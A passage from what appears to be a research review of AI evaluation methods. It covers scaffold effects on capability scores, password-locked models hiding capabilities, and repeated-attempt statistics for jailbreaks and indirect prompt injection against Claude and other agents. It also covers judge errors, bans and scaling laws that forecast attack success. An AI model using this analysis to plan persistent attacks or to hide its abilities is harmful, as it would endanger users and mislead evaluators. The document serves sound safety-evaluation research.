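Opus has the largest gap, 28 points, but its size depends on how one counts the excluded runs. During the experiment, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that the evaluation software could not handle. The error ended 314 runs, all with Claude models and all in the two scaffolds with planners. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus is 14 points. Leaving them out assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That is probably too optimistic, because the error arose in runs long enough for the software to have removed older text, and long runs tend to involve harder questions. If the lost runs in the scaffold with a rater had succeeded at the ReAct rate of 56%, the gap would be about 23 points.

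The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model operates itself, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Those two both have planners but are organised quite differently, yet Opus scored almost the same in them and much lower in ReAct. The tools may therefore explain much of the 28 points.

Starace considers the comparison between the two scaffolds with planners the clean one because they have identical tools. There, Haiku scored 26 points higher with a rater, perhaps because it had no other protection against its own bad plans. Gemini scored 11 points lower, and the other three models' scores changed by no more than about 4 points. No single design was best for every model.

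Starace also left reasoning off for all models to limit costs. An explicit plan probably helps a model more when it cannot reason at length before acting, so the gaps might be smaller in ordinary use.

Starace hypothesized that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easy questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. An evaluator who tests a scaffold only on easy tasks could conclude that it no longer matters for the strongest model, and then underestimate that model on hard tasks.

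An older comparison found a gap of similar size in software engineering. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) built a simple scaffold with a command shell, a Python shell and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified with this scaffold, compared with 62.2% for the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

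The higher score came from a public leaderboard, so this was not a controlled test. The simple scaffold stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens and did not use best-of-N. The best scaffolds typically used more computation and had instructions written for the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. Anthropic also released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so if the two scores come from different versions, a difference in weights could explain part of the gap.

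### Small gaps between coding tools

METR found almost no difference when it tested commercial scaffolds in February 2026. It had already measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and of GPT-5 with Triframe, and it then measured Opus 4.5 again in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To see how much the results depended on chance, METR repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

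METR also tested whether the commercial tools needed more tokens. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising somewhat near the limit of 8 million tokens per task, so METR ran the test again with 32 million. The preliminary estimate barely changed, whereas larger budgets kept improving results in AISI's tests on hacking puzzles.

The runs suggested why the products did no better. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once worked through a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR points out that people mostly use these tools interactively and check the work as it proceeds, whereas in its tasks the model works without human input.

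A model trained specifically for Codex might do better there than GPT-5 did. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives some evidence against this. The model's estimated time horizon was below one hour in Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold. The two estimates came from different sets of tasks, though, so the size of the difference is unreliable.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at ICML 2026, also found small differences in success. Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 command-line tasks in the open-source scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each model's success rates in any two scaffolds differed by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks. Only the largest difference was statistically significant.

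The scaffolds differed by up to a factor of 40 in the number of tokens used per solved task. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same for both models. Runs in Goose mostly failed through faulty reasoning, while those in OpenCode tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out. Under a tight token cap, the differences in token use could easily lead to large differences in success.

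### Why the results disagree

The large gaps appeared where one scaffold lacked something useful. Starace's ReAct had no search tool, and Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold stopped early and did not sample several solutions. METR compared established coding agents with one another, as did Vats and Golev. A missing tool or a tight limit seems to lower scores more than rearranging the same model's calls does. Haiku is an exception, since it lost 26 points with the same tools.

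The best score on a leaderboard also reflects the work of many teams, some of whom tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on SWE-Bench Verified of 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, they expected 55% and 66%. They thought the gap was smaller on Cybench because people had put far less effort into scaffolds for it. A small gap on a dangerous task may therefore mean only that few people have tried to build better scaffolds for that task.

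METR's test could also have missed a moderate difference between scaffolds. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50% success rate and about 30 minutes at 80%. On the logistic curve that METR fits to its results, these figures imply that doubling the time horizon would raise the success rate on a task from 50% to about 64%. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both scaffolds alike, but the test could still miss a difference of 8 percentage points, the largest that Vats and Golev found.

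METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR compared the commercial tools with the better of its two scaffolds for each model. Starace also notes that METR had spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its original time-horizon study. The null result is good evidence that a well-built general scaffold can match a commercial one on software tasks. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when an evaluator uses a default loop without checking it, or when outsiders build a scaffold for a particular purpose after release.

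Starace advises running at least one alternative scaffold, which takes little effort compared with the size of the error it can reveal. A much higher score shows that the original result was too low, but an unchanged score doesn't rule out a weakness that both scaffolds share.

### Capabilities hidden on purpose

These comparisons don't show how close the best scaffold came to the model's limit, because nobody knows the limit. Researchers can get around this by deliberately hiding a capability in a model and checking how much of it an evaluator's methods recover.

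In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. The models learned to imitate a strong model's answers when the password was present and a much weaker model's answers when it was absent. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a 1-billion-parameter model when the password was absent. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password, using the model's score with the password as their target.

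On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each one carries less information. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also recovered performance on other kinds, sometimes including skills locked behind a different password.

Training on poor demonstrations, which came from a weaker model, was less effective. The locked models surpassed the weaker model but did not reach their own full ability, however many examples they were trained on. When the researchers lacked good demonstrations but could judge answers, simple reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance, provided that the demonstrations used at the start were not too poor. Reinforcement learning can only reward good answers that the model produces, so it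 has little to reward if a lock makes them extremely rare. Repeated sampling has the same problem, even with a perfect verifier.

Prompting can also recover capabilities hidden by simple methods. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes password-locked models, and models merely told to underperform, as easy to elicit by prompting or further training. Writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting it continue also requires no training, and it partly recovers a suppressed capability, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). The paper also uses a harder test model, trained so that its internal representations change along with its answers when the password is absent.

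A weakness of these tests is that the hidden abilities are easy to recover. If almost any method can recover them, success shows little about whether a method would work on a model that hid its abilities better. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore adds training stages that make a model more resistant, one against prompting and another against further training. But training that makes a skill very hard to recover may have destroyed it, leaving nothing for an evaluator to find.

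Fine-tuning does not replace work on scaffolds because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, it cannot show how much a model would gain from tools or an agent scaffold. Their definition of a capability also depends on the prompt as well as the weights. A model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the skill itself. Asking a model to act as a translator is reasonable, but giving it a French dictionary is not. By that standard, an elaborate scaffold written for one benchmark may supply part of the skill. This matters when judging what the model knows, but hardly at all when judging what an attacker could do with it.

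### Scaffolds and measured safety

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras tested how scaffolds affect the behaviour of six models, using 60,112 scored evaluations. The benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses unsafe requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered the same questions directly and inside three scaffolds. One was a ReAct loop, and another had a critic that reviewed the first answer. The third, map-reduce, broke the question into parts, gave each part to a separate copy of the model and combined the results.

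| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from direct use |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

Gringras decided in advance to treat scores within 2 points of each other as practically equivalent. ReAct and the critic met this test, but map-reduce clearly did not. It did worst on truthfulness, where correct answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

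Much of the loss occurred because map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it divided a question, and three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. In a sample of 150 runs, half of the original inputs contained options, but at most five of the inputs at any worker position did. The copy that combined the results received the full question again, but by then the other copies had answered a different one.

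Gringras then tested a version that gave every worker the options, using 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. It recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. Across the five models, it recovered about 60% of the lost answers. This version also told workers to consider the options, so the recovery may not be due to the options alone.

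The format of a question affects results even without a scaffold. When the same sycophancy questions were open-ended instead of multiple-choice, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion rose from 34% to 53%. The scoring also changed, from matching a letter to a language model's judgement, so the rise does not show that the models became less sycophantic. A scaffold that changes the format unnoticed can therefore seem to have changed a model's values.

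### Effects that the averages hide

Map-reduce had almost no average effect on sycophancy, but only because the models changed in opposite directions. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 49% of direct answers and 32% of answers under map-reduce, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11% to 30%. A developer who relied on the average would badly misjudge the effect on either model.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the models' sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama 4 in about a quarter. When Opus left them out, it resisted the user 46% of the time, compared with 19% when it included them. Perhaps breaking up a question helps only if the sub-questions leave out the user's views. But the comparison is between different questions, so it does not establish the cause.

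The critic's small average effect also hides a trade-off. Some questions in the bias benchmark can be answered from the accompanying passage, while for others the correct answer is "unknown". With the critic, accuracy on the "unknown" questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

A further experiment suggests that the critic's instructions were the cause. It compared scaffolds that made the same four model calls but gave increasingly forceful instructions to look for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. The most forceful version lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. It also made models more likely to say that a question had no answer when the passage contained one. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised truthfulness scores. The wording of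 a scaffold's prompts can therefore affect scores more than the number of copies it runs.

These benchmarks provide little evidence about catastrophic misuse. They mostly cover stereotypes, common misconceptions and political opinions, and do not test whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Gringras did not test such dangerous abilities, partly because the results could reveal new methods of attack. The ReAct scaffold had only a calculator, a notepad and a function for searching the prompt, and the models called a tool in about a quarter of its recorded runs. An agent with a web browser and a command line could behave quite differently.

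The refusal results are the most relevant to misuse, and they are mixed. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 57% to 37%, but Llama 4's refusal rate for unsafe requests also fell, from 94% in direct use to 83%. Gringras does not establish why, though a single part of a harmful request may look harmless to the worker that receives it.

The 2-point margin is also far too wide for rare, severe failures. Suppose a scaffold raises the chance of a dangerous answer from 0.01% to 0.1% per attempt. The change would pass the equivalence test easily, but it would cut the average number of attempts an attacker needs from 10,000 to 1,000.

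## Experiments that repeat attempts against safety training

A refusal rate is usually an average, so it shows little about what happens when someone keeps asking. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), for example, reports tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights but have different safeguards. In one test, Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests, such as requests for malware, ten times each in its coding tool. With the extra production safeguards off, the model refused 90.3% of the time.

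Anthropic ran each request ten times, but the published table gives only the average, which doesn't show how much repeated tries help. If the same six requests succeeded every time and the rest never did, ten tries would achieve no more than one. If every request instead had a 9.7% chance of succeeding on each try, ten independent tries would succeed at least once on 64% of them. The results for each request could show which case is closer to the truth.

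### Twenty-five attempts to hijack an agent

Evaluators have published more figures for repeated attempts at agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone places instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's instructions.

NIST's *Technical Blog* describes tests, first published in January 2025, in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked an AI agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent was given ordinary office tasks in a simulated environment, and an attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task. Across five attacker tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts.

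If each attempt had a 57% chance of succeeding on every case, the odds of a case withstanding 25 independent attempts would be less than one in a billion. But about a fifth of the cases withstood all 25. The cases must differ greatly in difficulty, and a more persistent attacker using the same methods might not succeed on much more than 80% of them.

Better attacks raised the success rate more than repetition did. CAISI and AISI developed new attacks for this model on a random subset of the user tasks and tested them on the others. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments. An evaluator who only repeats old attacks can find that more attempts barely raise the success rate, even when the model is easy to hijack. According to NIST, more than 400 people in a later public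 contest made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each.

### Attempt curves in system cards

In November 2025, the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injection attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%. If each attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success in every case, the rates for Opus would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The measured rate was close to this at ten attempts but well below it at a hundred, because the remaining cases were increasingly those that resisted attack.

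Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Fable 5.1, the newest model in the table, has a much lower success rate on a single attempt, but the rate rises at least as steeply in proportion with repeated attempts. Fifteen attempts multiply the success rate by about 11 for Fable 5, 12 for Opus 5 and 14 for Fable 5.1. The last factor is based on the underlying count of five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and is close to 15, the most that independent attempts can achieve. At 0.07% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts would produce a success in at most about 7% of cases. With only five successes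 recorded, the true rate could easily be twice as high.

Other companies' models did worse on this benchmark. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly, because the benchmark's attacks would be too closely tailored to those models.

The 63% and 1% scores, recorded ten months apart, are not a reliable measure of progress because both the benchmark and the number of attempts changed. Scores for the same model can also change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 scored 2.0% at 15 attempts when it came out, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. By September, Opus 5's score was 4.8%, but Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and had begun to test with a safeguard that passes some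 requests to an older model. Comparisons within one system card are safer, and they do show improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But the card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so better resistance to hijacking does not imply more reliable refusal.

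Figures for repeated attempts are scarce outside Anthropic. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in the spring of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results at several attempt counts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published none for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since published more results. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and on an average of 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content. Given only that average, the attack success rate after a hundred independent attempts could be anywhere from 3.8%, if attacks always succeed in a few cases and never in the rest, to 98%, if all cases are equally vulnerable.

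### Two hundred attempts by an attacker that learns

The benchmark's attacks are fixed, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) gives a related reason for building an automated attacker: OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. A second version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models being tested reasoned before acting but had no filter for injected instructions.

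| Model | First version, attempts | First version, scenarios | Stronger version, attempts | Stronger version, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |

With the stronger attacker, a single attempt is almost five times as likely to succeed against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but after 200 attempts the number of scenarios with at least one success differs by only four. A filter can also stop most successful attempts and still do little against someone who can make 200. When Anthropic turned on the filter that inspects material before the model acts on it, the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.9% to 12.8%, but the number of scenarios with at least one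 success fell only from 38 to 36.

In each of nine scenarios, all 200 attacks on Fable 5.1 by the first version of Shade failed. By the rule of three, the success rate in each scenario is below about 1.5% per attempt, but this bound applies only to that attacker. The stronger attacker then succeeded in at least seven of the nine.

These figures describe the product more than the weights of Fable 5.1. When a safety classifier flags a request for cybersecurity reasons, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. In the second it handled about 64%, and roughly nine in ten of those led to a successful attack, accounting for every success in that test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. This doesn't show that the newer model is immune, because the classifier determined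 which requests reached it, and the ones it never answered may have been more dangerous.

In tests where the agent operates a computer through its screen, the fallback mattered less. Only 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) on Fable 5.1 succeeded. The two successes were in different scenarios, so an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in 2 of the 14.

### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

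In that computer-use test, five attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and two against Fable 5.1, but all five against Opus 5 were in the same scenario. Opus 5 therefore ranks below Fable 5.1 when individual attempts are counted and above it when scenarios are counted. The numbers are too small to establish which model is safer, and Anthropic treats the difference as noise, but they show that the two measures can rank the models differently.

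The evidence that rankings can reverse is better for attack methods. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran three published methods on 159 harmful requests in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, which mainly aims to predict large-scale results from small tests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, text augmentation succeeded less often than ADV-LLM on the first attempt but was ahead by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

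ADV-LLM still failed on about a quarter of the requests after 1,000 attempts, so its early lead came from requests on which it succeeded easily. Text augmentation was less likely to succeed on each attempt but could succeed on more of the requests. An evaluator who repeats only the attack that did best in a single-attempt test would miss the larger risk. The ranking of the attacks also depends on the target model. Against Llama-3.1-8B, ADV-LLM succeeded on every request within 1,000 attempts, and text augmentation succeeded on 97.6%.

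*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal on 50 requests to the small open model Vicuna-7B. A method called rewriting scored 64% with up to 25 answers per request, and one called DeepInception scored 32% with one answer. When both could produce at most five answers, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. Rewriting also went from five separate searches to one, and having fewer starting points caused part of the reversal.

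### How repetition collects a judge's mistakes

Every result on harmful requests depends on a person, or more often a program, judging whether an answer was harmful. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much this judgment matters when requests are repeated. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times, with the same wording and an ordinary temperature of 0.8. They counted a request as a success if any of its 100 answers was judged harmful.

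| How the answers were judged | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model that scores how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

With one answer per request, all three automatic checks gave 0%. Repetition therefore had a real effect, but its size ranges from 42 to 100 points depending on the check. Some of the answers that passed contained no refusal phrase but were incoherent text with words from the request, and would have been useless to anyone.

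A judge's errors add up over many attempts. Suppose that a model never gives a harmful answer to some request, but the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of its answers as harmful. If the errors are independent, the formula for repeated attempts applies with f in place of p. For f = 1%, the chance of at least one false success is 1% with one attempt, 39% with 50 and 63% with 100. A curve of attack success that climbs steadily to 100% may therefore reflect the judge's errors as much as the model's behaviour. As with other verifiers, missing some successes distorts the results less than counting false ones, so on balance repetition inflates measured success rates.

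A very small error rate could explain the gap between the stricter language model's 50% and the manual review's 42%, which is four requests out of 50. If the manual review was right, mistakenly flagging about one harmless answer in 700 would have been enough to produce the gap. Checking a judge on a few hundred single answers could easily miss an error that rare. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best answer.

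Real errors tend to recur on the same kind of answer, so the chance of an error grows more slowly with repeated attempts on requests that rarely produce such answers and faster on those that often do. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers and passing only that one to a classifier can also make matters worse, because this selects for whatever the scorer overrates, just as best-of-N does with a faulty reward model.

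The results of Feng and colleagues are open to the same doubt. They treat each attempt as a fresh draw of the attack, the model's answer and the judge's verdict, so a harmless answer wrongly judged harmful counts as a success. With 1,000 attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would record a success for 63% of requests to which the model never gave a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues used two judges, and one gave higher success rates in all six combinations of attack and model. The largest gap was for text augmentation against Llama-3.1-8B, where the rates were 97.6% and 88.0%. Agreement between the judges would not rule out errors they share.

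This problem affects hijacking tests less when the outcome is an action that a program can check. In Anthropic's browser tests, for example, a program checks whether the injected instruction took effect.

The manual figure of 42% rests on one author's personal impression of the answers, and nobody repeated the whole experiment. The model is also small and old, and a stronger model would probably produce less incoherent text for a lenient judge to accept. Still, if 42% is roughly right, asking the same question 100 times worked better than any of the eight attack methods that Nguyen and colleagues tried on this model. By the stricter language-model judge, repetition scored 50%, while the best attack scored 30% with a single answer per request. Published attack results therefore need a baseline in which someone sends the plain request as many times as the attack does.

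### Whether longer reasoning helps the defender

Extra computation can also help the defender. A model that reasons before it acts has more opportunity to notice that an instruction came from a web page and not from its user. Anthropic's card tests this by running two models with reasoning on and off against the same Shade attackers, without filters.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts, reasoning off | Successful attempts, reasoning on | Scenarios with a success, off and on |
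|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | Opus 5 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 29 and 27 of 40 |
| Coding, first attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.15% | 0.3% | 4 and 7 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 84.9% | 90.9% | 40 and 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 40.3% | 19.5% | 40 and 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 3.6% | 0.2% | 4 and 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7 and 4 of 14 |

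Reasoning lowered the attack success rate in four of the six comparisons, in some by a factor of two or more, and raised it in the other two. With Anthropic's filters on, reasoning again lowered the rate in four of six, but not the same four. For Sonnet 5 on computer use, for instance, attacks now succeeded slightly more often with reasoning (1.5%) than without it (1.0%).

These results support the claim that reasoning often helps, sometimes by a lot. They don't show whether more reasoning helps more, because reasoning was either on or off. The results for Opus 5 are also hard to interpret, because the older Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests to Opus 5 with a valid response in the first coding test. No requests to Sonnet 5 went to another model in that test, so its results are easier to interpret. Anthropic's earlier evidence of this kind also needs care, because Gray Swan discovered that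 the runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" in previous cards had used reasoning.

Even a clear benefit per attempt may disappear when an attacker can keep trying. Reasoning halved the stronger attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5, but this only doubles the average number of attempts the attacker needs. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios. The operator also pays for the additional reasoning on every request, including harmless ones.

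### Rate limits, bans and monitoring

In most of these tests, an attacker who fails can try again, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can limit how fast a customer sends requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Anthropic describes its Shade tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

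Detection can matter more than a lower success rate. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that after each failure the provider catches the attacker with probability d and ends the campaign. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

p / (p + d − pd)

With p = 1% and no detection, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If the provider catches 5% of failures and bans the account each time, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 17%, no matter how many attempts the attacker is willing to make. But someone who can open ten accounts, each with the same chance, has about an 84% chance of succeeding with at least one. The benefit of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to return under another name, which none of these experiments measured.

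Bans and rate limits don't protect models with downloadable weights, such as the Llama models that Nguyen and Feng and their colleagues tested, because the attacker can run the model privately. They may also do little against hijacking. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes, so that each recipient's agent faces only one attempt. At a success rate of 0.07% per attempt, the expected number of victims would be 0.7. The attempts would be far from independent, however, because all the agents read the same text, and an email that fools a model once may fool most of the agents that run on it.

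## Forecasts of large-scale search from small samples

To measure attack success at up to 1,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues ran each of their 159 harmful requests 10,000 times, or about 1.6 million runs for a single combination of attack, target model and judge. Few evaluators could afford this on a large model, yet a popular service handles far more requests in a day. Evaluators therefore usually have to use a small search to estimate what a large one would find. The unbiased estimator of pass@k can't do this, because it needs at least k samples per task.

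Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts is an obvious shortcut, but it biases forecasts downward. When Feng and colleagues used this method to forecast success at 1,000 attempts from 100, they underestimated it by an average of 12 percentage points.

### The Beta scaling law

Their own method estimates how success probabilities are spread across requests. A request with success probability p withstands N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, so the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of this quantity. Feng and colleagues assume that p follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

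p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

A small α puts many requests close to zero. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the second exponent by N, so the average has an exact form:

unbroken share = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / ( Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N) )

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, the ratio Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α), which gives

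ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

The exponent is α because the requests with no success after N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and for x near zero, the share of a Beta distribution below x is proportional to x^α.

To estimate α, Feng and colleagues count the successes for each request in n attempts and find the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. This allows for the chance that a request with no successes has a small positive p. They then remove C by dividing the law at N attempts by the law at n, which gives what they call the anchored estimator:

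ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. For 10,000 attempts, (n/N)^α is 0.01^0.3, or about 0.25. The share of requests that have not succeeded falls from 60% to 15%, so the forecast success rate is 85%. This forecast depends heavily on α. It would be 76% with α = 0.2 and 90% with α = 0.4.

The law also assumes that every request will eventually succeed, but some may never do so, for instance because a filter always blocks them. If half the requests are like this, attack success cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes. In the example, the 40% that had succeeded by the hundredth attempt would then be four fifths of the breakable requests. If α = 0.3 holds for the breakable half, success at 10,000 attempts is 47.5%, not 85%. A Beta distribution fitted to all requests would probably have a smaller α, which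 would reduce the error, but for any α above zero the forecast still approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues give a version of the law with a ceiling, but the ceiling is hard to estimate because a request that can never succeed and one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries look the same after 100 failures.

### A test over one order of magnitude

Feng and colleagues tested the anchored estimator on twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. Its forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The February 2026 version of the paper gives this figure in its abstract and main results but 1.25 in its introduction. The twelve errors it lists average 1.66, so 1.25 is probably left over from an earlier draft.

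An error in percentage points looks small when almost every request succeeds, and the true success rate was above 92% in eight of the twelve combinations. In one of them, the method forecast that 0.29% of requests would still fail after 1,000 attempts, but only 0.03% did. The error was 0.26 points, yet the forecast failure rate was roughly ten times too high. Nine of the twelve forecasts put the success rate too low, so a developer who relied on the method would tend to underestimate attackers. The worst forecast was 82.5%, when the true rate was 88.6%.

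Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already used the same distribution for mathematics, programming and harmful requests. They used 1 to 100 samples per problem to forecast success at 10 to 1,000 attempts, and checked the forecasts against 10,000 samples. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of two older methods, one of which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They also gave most of their samples to the hardest problems, because a problem with a 25% or a 75% chance of success per attempt is almost certain to be solved within 1,000 attempts either way.

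The older method, whose forecasts went above 100%, fits a straight line to the success curve on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues point out that a failure rate can be the sum of two power laws, one that starts large and falls quickly and another that starts small and falls slowly. The first dominates the early attempts, so the line follows it and misses the second, which determines the failure rate later. They warn that leading developers need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond what the paper's data could test.

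### Power law or log-normal

In September 2026, the physicist Biroli challenged the power law in *Escaping Alignment*. The paper adapts a model of glassy materials in which particles escape from traps of varying depth. In the adapted version, each request has a barrier E, and an attempt succeeds with probability e^(−E). If the barriers are roughly normally distributed across requests, the success probabilities are roughly log-normal.

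A log-normal distribution has far fewer values extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution with a similar spread, so an attacker runs out of very hard requests sooner. The decline in the unbroken share therefore has no fixed exponent and steepens on logarithmic axes as attempts increase.

Biroli attacked open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to a model's internal representation of a harmful prompt. For two Qwen models, he fitted the log-normal law to results from up to 100 noisy variations of each of 400 prompts, then tested it with 10,000. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two variations to more than 2 at several hundred. Beyond the fitted range, the log-normal forecasts of the share of prompts still unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for the beta forecasts.

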